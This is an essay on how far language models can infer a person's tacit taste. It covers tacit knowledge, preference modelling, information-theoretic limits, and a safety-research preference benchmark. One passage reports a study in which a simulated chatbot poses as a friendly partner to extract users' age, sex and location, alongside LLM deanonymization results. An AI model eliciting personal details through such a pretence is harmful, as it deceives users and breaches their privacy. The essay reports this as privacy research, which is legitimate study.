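# Eliciting tacit human taste: what language models can infer and what people have to supply

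## What tacit taste is and how a language model could come to have it

Tacit taste is a standard of judgment that a person applies but cannot fully put into words. Editors use it to choose between drafts, designers to reject a layout, scientists to decide which idea deserves a year of work, and most people to compare two job offers with similar terms. Language models, programs that learn from large collections of text to predict how a text continues, now draft, rank and select things for people in all of these areas. To do this well for a particular person, a model has to predict judgments that the person may be unable to explain.

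Suppose the editor of a general-interest magazine has two possible openings for an article about flood maps. Opening A begins with a surveyor who wades down a street before dawn to read a water gauge. Opening B begins with the article's finding that a third of the houses that flooded last winter lie outside the city's official flood zone. The editor's judgment is good enough to run the magazine on, and she chooses B within seconds. When the writer asks why, she says B gets to the point sooner. That is true, but it cannot be her whole standard, because when the writer then squeezes the finding into the first six words, she likes the result less than either A or B.

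People use the word "taste" both for a trained skill and for a personal liking. *Why We Like Things* (Nguyen, 2026) collects examples of both from the technology industry's current argument over what AI leaves for people to do. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, calls taste "a new core skill", something a person can train and have more or less of. The music producer Rick Rubin, who says he has no technical ability, told an interviewer in 2023 that people pay him for his confidence in his own taste. Here the word means what he likes. Both senses apply to the editor. Her publisher praises her taste because her choices match what other good editors would choose. A colleague who prefers A calls it a matter of taste, meaning that neither of them has made a mistake. A model could do well on one kind of taste and badly on the other.

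### Knowing more than one can tell

The classic account of such judgments comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (2009, first published in 1966). Polanyi had argued in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that a person who performs a skilled act attends to a whole while relying on many particulars that make it up. He called the attention to the whole focal and the reliance on the particulars subsidiary. A cyclist attends to the ride and relies on a pattern of small muscular acts, though he may have no idea, or a quite wrong idea, how he keeps his balance. The editor attends to the opening and relies on its rhythm, the order of its facts and her memory of thousands of other openings. If she turns her attention to the particulars, she may lose the whole. Polanyi gave the example of repeating the word "table" twenty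 times while attending to the movement of lips and tongue, which makes its meaning dissolve.

Polanyi could cite experiments from around 1950 in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but they named the wrong syllables when questioned. Their reports were presumably sincere, yet lacked information that their behaviour revealed. The editor's "it gets to the point sooner" may be a report of this kind.

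Recognising a face is Polanyi's other main case. We can pick out an acquaintance at a glance, but any description we give of him would also fit millions of strangers. The British police of the time worked around this with a slide file of 550 facial characteristics, from which a witness chose the eyes, lips and chin closest to those he remembered. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works because the witness can match each drawn feature against the whole face he remembers without being able to describe that face. People can often choose between options even when they can't describe what they are looking for, which is the main reason elicitation (getting a person to produce evidence of their preferences) so often uses comparisons and examples as well as direct questions.

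Tacit knowledge is still open to some analysis. Polanyi granted that motion studies can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, and that this helps in training. But he held that the analysis is always incomplete, because the learner must also discover the knack of coordinating those acts. Teaching by example also leaves something for the pupil to discover. The teacher points at instances, and the pupil has to work out what they have in common, which the teacher was unable to tell him. This part of the theory is encouraging for language models, because a learner that generalises well from instances does not need the rule.

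Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied since the 1970s how scientists pass on skills, thinks Polanyi's term conflates three kinds of knowledge. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) separates them by why the knowledge stays unsaid.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins says it is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. The editor ran an article last month that also opened with a man in waders, and it has not occurred to her to tell the writer. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do but its owner cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. The editor reads openings under her breath and reacts where a sentence leaves her short of air. Collective tacit knowledge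 belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by living there. Collins's examples include the rules of a language and the judgment needed to cycle through traffic. The editor's sense that scenes at dawn have become a cliché is collective. It is right only because of what other magazines print and what readers have come to expect, and it could stop being right without any change in her.

Collins thinks relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be explained, but that collective knowledge can't be, as far as anyone can now foresee. He adds that the three usually occur together and feel alike to the person who lacks them. He notes that a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may deviate and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge. So when the editor says "I just know", she may be relying on both a fact that one good question would bring out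 and a convention that questioning could never fully bring out.

### Four parts of a judgment

Collins's classification explains why a standard goes unstated. Anyone who wants to predict the editor's choices also has to ask how far her standard is her own and how far it holds from one occasion to the next. For that it helps to treat a judgment as a sum:

judgment = shared taste + personal taste + context + noise

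Shared taste is the part of taste on which members of a group or profession agree. The editor rejects a third opening that begins with a dictionary definition of "flood", as almost any magazine editor would. Personal taste is the stable part of her judgment that differs from the group's. Most of her colleagues would run A, but she picks B, and she has preferred plain statements to scenes for years. Context is the circumstances that shift her choice in a repeatable way. If the preceding article also opens with a statistic, she picks A, and she would do so again in any similar issue. Noise is the remaining variation. Late one Friday she picks A even though nothing about the issue has changed, and on Tuesday she returns to B and can find no reason for the difference.

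Two of these borders are not fixed. What counts as shared depends on the group, since a preference that sets the editor apart from other editors may be standard among investigative reporters. What counts as context rather than noise depends on what someone has recorded. If the editor made her Friday choice because she had just read a complaint about dry openings, the choice looks like noise only because nobody recorded the complaint. Many psychologists would add that people partly construct their preferences as they answer, which makes the stable part harder to define as well.

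Research on visual taste shows how to separate some of these parts. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women, mostly psychology students, rate 100 abstract artworks for liking and 100 men's faces for attractiveness, and repeat the ratings a week later. When everyone rates some pictures higher than others, the difference reflects shared taste. When one rater departs from the rest on a particular picture, and does so in the same way a week later, the departure reflects personal taste. A departure that does not recur counts as error, which is why a second session was necessary. For the participants who followed their own taste, the variation in ratings divided as follows.

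| Source of variation | Abstract artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste (differences between pictures) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Personal taste (this rater with this picture) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Rater's general level (high or low marks for everything) | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Session effects, all together | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Error | 22.6% | 18.2% |

Personal taste makes up 74% of the top two rows' combined total for artworks and 36% for faces. The row for the rater's general level is ambiguous, because a person who rates everything low may be hard to please or may use the scale differently. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* therefore counts only the interaction between rater and item as personal. Leder and colleagues report the figures both ways, and including the general level raises the personal share to 79% for artworks and 44% for faces. *Appreciation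 of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports a similar range for voices when the general level is excluded, between 59% (speech to infants) and 75% (speech to adults).

These percentages should not be applied to prose. The raters of the artworks were lay viewers, whereas an editor has learned to share many of her profession's judgments. The study also did not measure context in the sense used here, because the conditions were the same in both weeks and any unnoticed change in a rater's circumstances was counted as error. Another result is relevant to the editor, though. When Leder and colleagues told half of the participants to ignore their own taste and rate as other people would, the personal share fell from 36% to 27% for faces, but only from 74% to 68% for artworks. Asking people to apply a common standard changes their ratings rather little when they have little idea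 what that standard is.

### How a model can come by taste

A language model can acquire something of these standards by three routes, which differ in whose judgments they bring in.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters to predict each next word or part of a word. That text includes book reviews, style guides, workshop advice, arguments about prose, and a great deal of prose that editors have selected. To predict how a critic will finish the sentence "the opening drags because", a model has to learn some of what makes critics say that openings drag. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby, whom Nguyen interviewed, disputes the idea that taste is the last thing unique to humans, because language models already contain judgments of taste, from literary criticism to the ratings that people give to model responses.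 Pretraining mostly supplies shared taste and the tastes of many groups. It supplies nothing directly about this particular editor unless she has published or others have written about her.

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that a language model can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, meaning implicitly represented rules that causally affect a system's behaviour. Collins does not apply the word "knowledge" to machines because they do not share human social life. For predicting the editor's choice, this dispute matters less than the factual question of how much of a group's taste gets written down.

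Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, think that the written record at the frontier of a field contains too little of what experts use to judge new work. Collins had earlier sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the orthodox way of detecting the waves. One called it professionally done, but they recognised it as fringe work and chose not to pursue it. Their reasons included the unknown journal, the unknown author and tacit aspects of the style. Collins and Thorne argue that experts form such judgments mainly by talking within closed groups, and that language models cannot or do not currently access that talk. The argument is weaker for the journal's obscurity and the author's thin record, which leave written traces a model could use, than for the feel of a crank paper or what an apprentice physicist learns to ignore,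 which leave far fewer. At the magazine, the equivalent of the physicists' talk is whatever the editor says about openings in the weekly meeting.

The second route is training on preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two items of which a person has marked one as better. Developers collect many such pairs and commonly use them to train a reward model, which scores how much people will like an output; they then adjust the language model towards outputs that score well. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item a score *s* and makes the probability of a choice a logistic function of the difference between two scores:

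P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person picks B is one half. If B scores 1.0 higher, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, and if B scores 2.0 higher, it is about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

The formula gives the same result whether people disagree with each other or one person is inconsistent. If ten editors compare the openings and seven choose B, the best-fitting lead for B is about 0.85, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70. If a single editor makes the comparison ten times and chooses B seven times, the fitted lead is the same. But the split among ten editors may come entirely from stable personal tastes, whereas the single editor's split has to come from context or noise. When developers pool pairs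 from many people under one score per item, opposing personal tastes cancel out, and the reward model learns something close to the group's average. Pairs from one person reflect that person's taste, but one person produces few of them.

The third route is to supply information in the prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The prompt is the text a model receives when someone uses it, and it can include a list of criteria, a description of the issue being prepared, or fifty of the editor's past choices and edits. Any material that depends on a person's taste and is available to the model counts as evidence about that person, and for most people the prompt is the easiest place to put it. The model can also learn about the context from the prompt.

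In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, real mathematics tutoring conversations in which a pupil makes a mistake, together with replies from novice and expert tutors. The model had to write out the steps by which the experts decide what to say. The researchers compared this guidance with a three-step framework that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with expert tutors. GPT-4o wrote better replies with the guidance drawn from the experts' behaviour than with the interview framework, and human novices who used that guidance came closer to the experts' scores. GPT-4o also rated the replies. The researchers checked its ratings against experienced human tutors on 40 conversations, and they report that the findings hold with models from other providers. The result fits Polanyi's claim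 well, though one framework from one set of interviews is a narrow sample of what experts can articulate. It is evidence about shared taste, because it concerns what expert tutors have in common. The same comparison can be made for a single person by measuring how much better a model trained on their judgments predicts those judgments than a model given only their stated criteria. This difference can be called the "articulability gap".

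### Measuring what the model does not know

To say how much any of this material helps, one needs a unit of uncertainty. Entropy, the usual measure, is the average amount of information that an outcome supplies to someone who knows only the probabilities. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a foregone conclusion has 0. Suppose that a model knows nothing about the editor except that she edits a magazine, and that on this basis it gives B a 70% chance and A 30%. Such an expectation, held before any evidence about the person, is a population prior. Its entropy is

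−0.7 × log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

A forecast of 70% sounds fairly well informed, but it has removed only 0.12 of the 1 bit of uncertainty in a coin toss.

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another. Suppose the model considers it equally likely that the editor's past choices would show a marked liking for plain statements, which would raise its forecast for B to 90%, or no such liking, which would lower it to 50%. The remaining entropy would be 0.47 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second, or about 0.73 bits on average. The model started with 0.88 bits, so the mutual information between her past choices and this choice is about 0.15 bits. Because this is an average, the model can still end up less certain than it began, as it does in the second case, though it is better calibrated. The mutual information between her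 choice and a fact that has no bearing on it is zero.

Noise in the editor's choices limits how well a model can predict them. If she would choose her usual favourite only nine times in ten, even given a complete account of her taste and of the occasion, 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain whatever the model learned. The model could therefore remove at most 0.41 of the original 0.88 bits.

In this comparison, capability means how well a model uses the information it has. It is easy to confuse with having more information, because new generations of models usually have both advantages. Collins and Thorne discuss a deliberately silly variant of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about choosing among three doors. ChatGPT failed it in 2023, but language models were solving it a year or so later. Collins and Thorne attribute the improvement to changes in the human writing available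 to the models, or to corrections made by hand, rather than to better reasoning. A before-and-after comparison can't establish whether they are right, because the models and the writing changed over the same period. Any claim that newer models have better taste faces the same problem.

The cleaner comparison between an older model and a more capable one holds the information fixed. Both learn from the same general text, and both get the same writings, choices, edits and answers from the editor and the same description of the issue she is putting together. Neither model can predict the noise in her judgment, since noise is unpredictable by definition. Whether the more capable model better predicts her shared taste, personal taste and response to context depends on how much useful information the older model failed to use in the same material.

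## Why a more capable model cannot supply information it has no evidence for

If two models receive the same fifty past choices from the editor, the more capable one will probably learn more from them. But the improvement has to stop at some point, because the choices contain only so much information about her taste. Her taste affects what she writes, chooses, edits and answers, and these make up the evidence about her. The model processes this evidence into a prediction. According to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing can preserve or lose information about her taste but cannot add any.

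### The data processing inequality

Let T be the editor's taste, E all the evidence about her that the model has, and M whatever the model produces from it, such as a forecast or a draft. If her taste affects the output only by way of the evidence, the three form a chain, T → E → M, and

I(T; M) ≤ I(T; E)

where I is mutual information. Yao Xie, in lecture notes for a course at Duke University, puts it more bluntly: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference".

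The proof takes two lines. There are two ways to add up the information that E and M together provide about T, and they must give the same total:

I(T; E) + I(T; M | E) = I(T; M) + I(T; E | M)

The vertical bar means "given". The second term on the left is zero because someone who already has all the evidence learns nothing more about the editor from the model's output. The second term on the right cannot be negative, so I(T; E) is at least as large as I(T; M). The two are equal only if the output keeps all the relevant information in the evidence. Most outputs lose a good deal of it. For example, the bare answer "B" carries at most one bit, even if the model has inferred much more.

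If two editors have different tastes but have left exactly the same evidence, any model, however capable, has to make the same forecast for both. When their choices differ, a forecast that names a single choice will be wrong about at least one of them.

The theorem requires a complete chain, so E must include all the model's evidence about the editor's taste. If she once wrote a column about openings and it was in the model's training data, the column is part of E. So is a line in the prompt where her assistant mentions that she hates scenes at dawn. When a model's output seems to reflect more about a person than E could provide, the first thing to check is whether E omits a source.

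Apart from its evidence about this editor, the model has general knowledge about editors, which shapes its population prior. The inequality still holds when both sides are conditioned on that knowledge, and the model cannot use it to distinguish this editor from another with the same evidence.

The chain also assumes that the model does not alter the taste it is predicting. If the editor reads the model's drafts every day for a year and grows to like them, the drafts may match her taste better than inference from her earlier choices would have allowed. The improvement would then come from a change in her taste rather than from better inference.

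### From 70% to 95%

Suppose one hidden trait, a liking for plain statements, determines which of the two openings an editor chooses. Editors with the trait choose B and editors without it choose A. Seventy per cent of magazine editors have the trait. Noise and context have no effect, so a model that knew whether an editor had the trait would always predict the choice correctly.

With no evidence about her, the best a model can do is predict B, which is right 70% of the time.

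Suppose the model now has a past text of hers, such as an old review in which she comments on another writer's opening, and that such texts correctly indicate whether an editor has the trait 80% of the time. Of every 100 editors, 70 have the trait, and the text points to B for 56 of them and to A for 14. Of the 30 without it, the text points to A for 24 and to B for 6. A model that follows the text is right about 80 editors, but it should be more confident when the text points to B. It is then right in 56 of 62 cases, or 90%. When the text points to A, it is right in only 24 of 38, or 63%, because most editors prefer B.

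Finally, someone asks the editor directly about the trait. Such answers are right 95% of the time, so a model that follows them is 95% accurate. Adding the text doesn't raise accuracy if the errors in the two sources are independent, because the answer is more likely to be right than the text whenever they conflict. The text still reduces uncertainty a little, because the answer is even more likely to be right when the text agrees with it.

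| What the model has | Best possible accuracy | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence about the editor | 70% | 0.88 bits |
| One past text | 80% | 0.65 bits |
| Her answer to one question | 95% | 0.26 bits |
| The text and the answer | 95% | 0.21 bits |

A more capable model does better at the start of this sequence. A model that knows nothing about what editors like can only guess, and would be right half the time. One that has learned the habits of the profession reaches 70% without any help from the editor. Getting from 70% to 80% requires that the text exist and that the model understand what it implies, so a weaker model might stay at 70% even with the text in front of it. Getting from 80% to 95% requires an answer from the editor. A capable model may think of the question, but until she answers it, even a model of unlimited ability stays at 80%.

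A text can carry a small amount of information without making predictions more accurate. If a text indicated the trait correctly only 65% of the time, accuracy would stay at 70%, because B would remain the better guess even when the text pointed to A. The text would still carry about 0.06 bits, and several such texts together could change the prediction.

The example sets 80% as the most that any reader could get from the text, but nobody knows that figure for a real text. When a model predicts an editor badly, the information may be missing from the text, or it may be there in a form that the model can't use.

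### What a better reader can extract

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the second possibility with a file of intercepted messages in code. By the ordinary measure, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decode them. To a reader who can't decode them they are useless. The researchers therefore define information relative to V, the set of prediction methods that an observer has available:

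I_V(E → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | E)

Here H_V(T) is the observer's uncertainty after using the best method in V without the evidence, and H_V(T | E) is the uncertainty after using the best method in V with the evidence. If V contains every possible method, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, the data processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. For example, decoding the messages makes them more useful to the same reader.

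A more capable model has a larger V and can lower both terms. A lower H_V(T) means a better population prior, like the step from 50% to 70% in the example, and a lower H_V(T | E) means the model infers more from the same traces. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) draws a related distinction between the structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from data and the part it cannot tell from randomness. An editor's record may contain both. Her switches between statements and scenes may look random to a weak model, while a stronger model detects that she chooses a scene whenever the preceding article opened with a number.

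The data processing inequality does not imply that capability does little. But Xu and colleagues prove that if the evidence is statistically independent of the thing to predict, its usable information is zero for every V, the set of models allowed to make the prediction. Computing power helps recover the plans from the coded messages because the messages contain them, and it would not help if the messages were unrelated to the plans.

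### How much people reveal without meaning to

Privacy researchers have the best evidence on how much of an ordinary person's record is still unread, and it suggests that people leave more traces than they think.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how well nine language models could infer personal attributes from Reddit comments. The researchers collected 520 profiles with 5,814 comments, read them, and recorded up to eight attributes of each user, including age, location, occupation and income, where they could work them out. In one of the paper's examples, a commenter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the person lives in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns. Across all attributes, GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time.

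These results are from 2023 and are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the comparison between models is still useful. On the same comments, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was right 51% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter version 66%, so the more capable model inferred more from the same evidence.

Such traces are also hard to remove. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser and deleted every place name it detected. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to about 55%, which is still high for text without place names. The model could use regional slang and other small cues that the anonymiser missed. *Beyond PII* (2025) reports a similar weakness in tools that warn people about personal details before they send a message to a chatbot. These tools are much better at detecting a city's name than a landmark that identifies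 the city.

The 85.5%, however, covers only attributes that the researchers could infer themselves and were at least "quite certain" of, so it does not measure how much of a person's life can be read from their comments. A user who never hinted at his age has no age label, so no model could get it wrong. The test mostly leaves out cases where the evidence is missing, which is where the inequality matters most.

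*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing taste. The researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films both in the site's largest film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. They split each user's posts by forum into two profiles containing only film reviews, then had a language model match the profiles that belonged to the same person.

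In this experiment, raising GPT-5.2's reasoning setting from low to high increased the share of matches the system found from 5.2% to 8.5%, at a threshold where 90% of the matches it named were correct. The amount of evidence made a much larger difference. The system found 3.1% of matches for users whose two halves had only one film in common, and 48.1% for users with ten or more films in common.

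That comparison is too uneven to show that evidence matters more than capability. It covered a narrow range of capability (two settings of one model) and a wide range of evidence (one film against ten), and people who mention the same ten films in two places probably write more in general. In another experiment by Lermen and colleagues, capability made a large difference. They linked LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, at a stricter threshold where 99% of the named matches were correct. A search for similar profiles found 4.4% of the matches. When language models reasoned about the search's top hundred candidates, the figure rose to 45.1%. Career histories contain many identifying details, and the search alone had used them poorly.

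These studies also don't measure taste. Two reviews that praise the same actor in the same scene may be enough to identify the reviewer, but not to predict whether she will like the next film. If a model infers from the editor's emails that she is in her fifties and used to be a court reporter, it can replace its prior for magazine editors with one for former court reporters of that age. The new prior is useful, but it still describes the shared taste of a group, only a smaller one. To learn how she differs from other former court reporters, the model needs evidence of her own judgments.

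A capable model can also gather evidence. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that poses as a friendly conversation partner and tries to find out users' age, sex and where they live. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who had instructions not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's guesses were right 59.2% of the time. Real people might be more or less careful than the simulated users, but either way the chatbot's information came from the replies. Its skill was in getting users to say things it could draw conclusions from, and an honest assistant could use the same skill to ask the editor more productive questions than "What do you like?"

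### Whether missing taste is a structural limit

Some writers hold that no amount of scale will give language models taste, because text leaves out what taste depends on. Chenyu Yang of Southern Methodist University distinguishes craft, which one can evaluate from inside a domain, from taste, which requires a standpoint outside it. Yang argues that text is a low-dimensional projection of bodily experience that drops the sensory and situational dimensions people use to judge, so models write prose that is competent but recognisably hollow.

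A model can't recover from text what the text does not contain. This argument is close to the data processing inequality, applied to experience rather than taste. But text can still contain what is needed to predict a judgment. If an editor tests sentences by her breathing, a model that has seen enough of her cuts can learn to predict which sentences she will cut, even though the text doesn't record her breathing and the model has never breathed.

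The hollowness Yang describes is also a matter of shared taste, if readers in general recognise it. Developers can ask thousands of readers which of two passages is hollow and train on their answers. They may do this badly or not want to do it, but they could collect the evidence. Yang's argument seems stronger about context. Yang cites the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI about knowing which facts matter in a situation, to argue that no list made in advance can include every feature that might affect a judgment. The editor may reject an opening because the photograph on the facing page already shows a man in waders. A model that has not been given the page layout cannot infer this, however good its taste. Giving it the layout would fix this particular problem, and Yang accepts that current systems' confinement to text need not be permanent.

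*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) locates the limit in preference pairs. What counts as better depends on the context and on many interacting qualities, but the person's mark records only which item won. The paper calls this loss "not a practical limitation that more data could overcome". One mark on one pair clearly loses information, since it carries at most one bit. But it doesn't follow that more data could not overcome the loss, because different marks can lose different things. The additional data has to be able to show something that the earlier data could not. In the editor's example, one past text gives 80% accuracy. Five texts whose errors are independent give 94% if the model goes with the majority, which is nearly as good as her direct answer. If she wrote all five to a former employer's house style, however, they may all be wrong together, and five could be worth little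 more than one.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, offers a more formal version. Cao, an independent researcher, models human feedback as a chain with two stages. A person's values shape a judgment, and the judgment shapes the feedback that the model receives. Limited attention restricts the first stage and limited powers of expression restrict the second, so the feedback carries no more information about the values than the narrower stage lets through. Cao then applies Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum on errors when someone must identify one of several possibilities from limited information. In the simplest case, with M equally likely tastes and C bits that get through,

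error rate ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

Suppose that editors come in 16 equally common types, so that log₂ M is 4. If the feedback carries one bit, a model will misidentify at least half of the editors' types. This bound is loose, because one yes-or-no answer can at best cut 16 types to 8, which would make the actual error rate 87.5%. The bound falls to 25% with two bits and to zero with three.

Cao concludes that extra labels alone cannot overcome this bound while the capacity stays fixed. But if each new answer adds information about the same taste, the total information in the feedback grows and the bound falls. For shared taste, developers can increase the total by asking more people. For the editor's personal taste, the total is limited to what she has time to judge and is able to express. The bottleneck is therefore more serious for personal taste, though it limits the evidence, not what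 a model could do with more of it.

*Taste Is Not a Moat*, an essay by a software engineer, takes the opposite side from Yang but reaches a compatible conclusion. It argues that good judgment gives people only a temporary advantage, because each new model raises the standard that anyone can get by default. Yet it also recommends having the model interview its user with paired examples and write down what it learns, since otherwise the output drifts towards the median. The claim about rising defaults concerns shared taste, and the interviews are still needed because even a high default is not the user's own taste.

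### Whether GPT-4 already knew what people value

AI safety researchers have had a version of this argument about human values in general. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, addressed researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had long warned that it would be hard to make a powerful AI do what people want. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had told a story about a man who wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building. A device that grants the wish by maximising her distance from the building might throw her out of it. The man also wants her alive and unhurt, along with much else he didn't think to mention.

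Barnett argued that GPT-4 made one part of this problem look easier than MIRI had suggested. It generally did what people meant, even when their literal words left things out, and it usually gave a reasonable answer when asked whether a described outcome was good. Barnett thought this put it on the way to a usable "human value function", about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgment. He stressed that people could consult these judgments openly, which is a stronger claim than that GPT-4 had some hidden understanding of values. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

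Barnett's standard of success is the judgment of ordinary humans, so his argument concerns shared taste, or shared values. In the burning building example, nearly everyone would want their mother out of the fire alive, so a model can fill in that part of the wish without knowing anything about the person who made it. Even if Barnett is entirely right about this, the model still has no evidence of whether the editor prefers A or B.

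One commenter replied that a program could also telephone a random person and ask what is good, and nobody would call that progress on AI safety. Others thought the comparison unfair because a person on the telephone is slow and lacks context, while a language model can take in all the context a system has. In the editor's case, both sides are partly right. If 70% of editors prefer B and a writer telephones another editor at random to ask which opening he would run, his choice will match the editor's only 58% of the time, because either of them may be in the minority. A model that predicts the majority preference will match her choice 70% of the time, but neither method uses any information about her in particular.

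### Knowing a preference and acting on it

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. The hard part, he wrote, is getting what people value into the AI's preferences, not just its predictions. He said the complexity of human wishes matters because it makes what has to be put there more complicated. Barnett answered that he had not attributed the other view to MIRI, and that his point was about specifying values in a form people could use. Another commenter added that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the goals nobody wants, so easier specification is not very reassuring. Someone else asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and had none of its own.

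Yudkowsky's confidence about prediction seems reasonable for people in general and for any individual who has left enough evidence. It is not justified for personal taste that has left no evidence, because the data processing inequality applies to a superintelligence as much as to GPT-4.

His distinction between prediction and preference also applies at the magazine. A model might predict with 90% confidence that the editor will choose B, and still draft openings like A because its developers trained it on the pooled ratings of people who enjoy scenes. More evidence about her would not help, because the model already has the information and is not using it. Conversely, a model whose default style is plain may please her without any information about her. To tell these cases apart, one has to ask the model to predict her choice as well as to write for her.

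One proposal for getting an AI to act well is to instruct it to do what a given person, such as an editor, would have wanted after careful thought. This can help a model that has fifty of the editor's choices by directing it to write for her and not for the average reader. But the instruction would be the same for any editor, so it adds no information about this one. If the model has no other evidence, it can only substitute what editors usually want, and it may do so in a confident tone that makes the substitution hard to notice. The phrase "after careful thought" also requires a judgment that the editor has not yet made and that might depend on which arguments she hears first.

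An essay in the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge* predicts that AI will continue to lack taste for commercial reasons. Its author thinks taste consists largely of rejecting things, and that companies sell more when their models agree with everybody. A model that prefers spring with one user and autumn with another has no preference. The author grants that AI is "not intrinsically incapable" of taste, so the prediction is about what companies will choose to build, not about a lack of information.

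Some of this flexibility is desirable in a model that works for the editor, since it should recommend different openings to people with different tastes. But it shouldn't give up a well-supported prediction too easily. Suppose it has recommended B based on fifty of her past choices, and she replies, "Are you sure?" Her reply is rather weak evidence that she prefers A, so a model that immediately switches to A gives it too much weight compared with everything else it knew about her.

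## Testing how far greater capability alone improves judgments of taste

The simplest way to find out what a model already knows about the editor's taste is to have it predict choices she has already made. Someone collects a hundred pairs of openings, hides which opening she chose in each pair, and asks the model to guess her choices with no information about her. The model then receives a fixed set of evidence, such as fifty of her other choices, and predicts the same hundred again. Testing a weaker and a stronger model this way gives four scores. Suppose they are as follows.

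| | No evidence about her | Fifty past choices |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 60% | 63% |
| Stronger model | 70% | 80% |

The stronger model scores 10 points higher than the weaker one in the first column, a gain that can only come from a better population prior. In the second column, it scores 17 points higher. The fifty choices add 10 points to the stronger model's score and only 3 to the weaker model's, so the weaker model must be leaving much of the evidence unused. If the choices had improved neither score, the test could not have shown whether they contained little information or both models had failed to extract it.

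The magazine printed the openings she chose, so a model trained on its articles might recognise them. It is safer to use unpublished drafts or choices she made after the model was trained. A hundred pairs may also be too few, because a score of 70% would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, and even the gap between 60% and 70% in the first column could easily be luck.

### Predicting researchers' preferences with no evidence about them

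The most informative recent test of the first column is in AI safety research, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could identify which of two research proposals an experienced safety researcher had preferred. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for the study, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The whole process took about ten minutes per proposal.

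Working alone, the researchers hardly agreed. When one of them preferred one of two proposals for the same question, a researcher from the other discussion pair shared that preference only 53% of the time. Agreement was no higher after discussion, at 49%. But the researchers had also marked their confidence as weak, medium or strong, and after discussion their strongly confident preferences matched those of the other pair 68% of the time, compared with 42% for medium confidence and 46% for weak. Among strongly confident preferences where the two scores differed by at least two points, agreement was 83%, although fewer than twenty pairs met that condition.

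Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from preferences that passed both filters. To get more preferences, they also compared proposals that the same researcher had scored under different questions, which gave 166 pairs. Four proposals each appeared in 21 to 40 pairs, so the team capped every proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues drew one score for each proposal in a pair from researchers who had not discussed it with the person whose preference served as the correct answer. They drew the scores separately because often no second researcher had scored both proposals. The higher score went to the preferred proposal in 77% of the 85 pairs that did not end in a tie. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they report 83% agreement.

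This filtering makes a benchmark possible, but it limits what the 77% means. On unfiltered pairs, a model that perfectly predicted one researcher's preferences would match another's only slightly more often than chance. The 92 pairs are those where someone saw a large difference and felt sure of it. They are more like the editor's choice between a decent opening and a dictionary definition than her choice between A and B.

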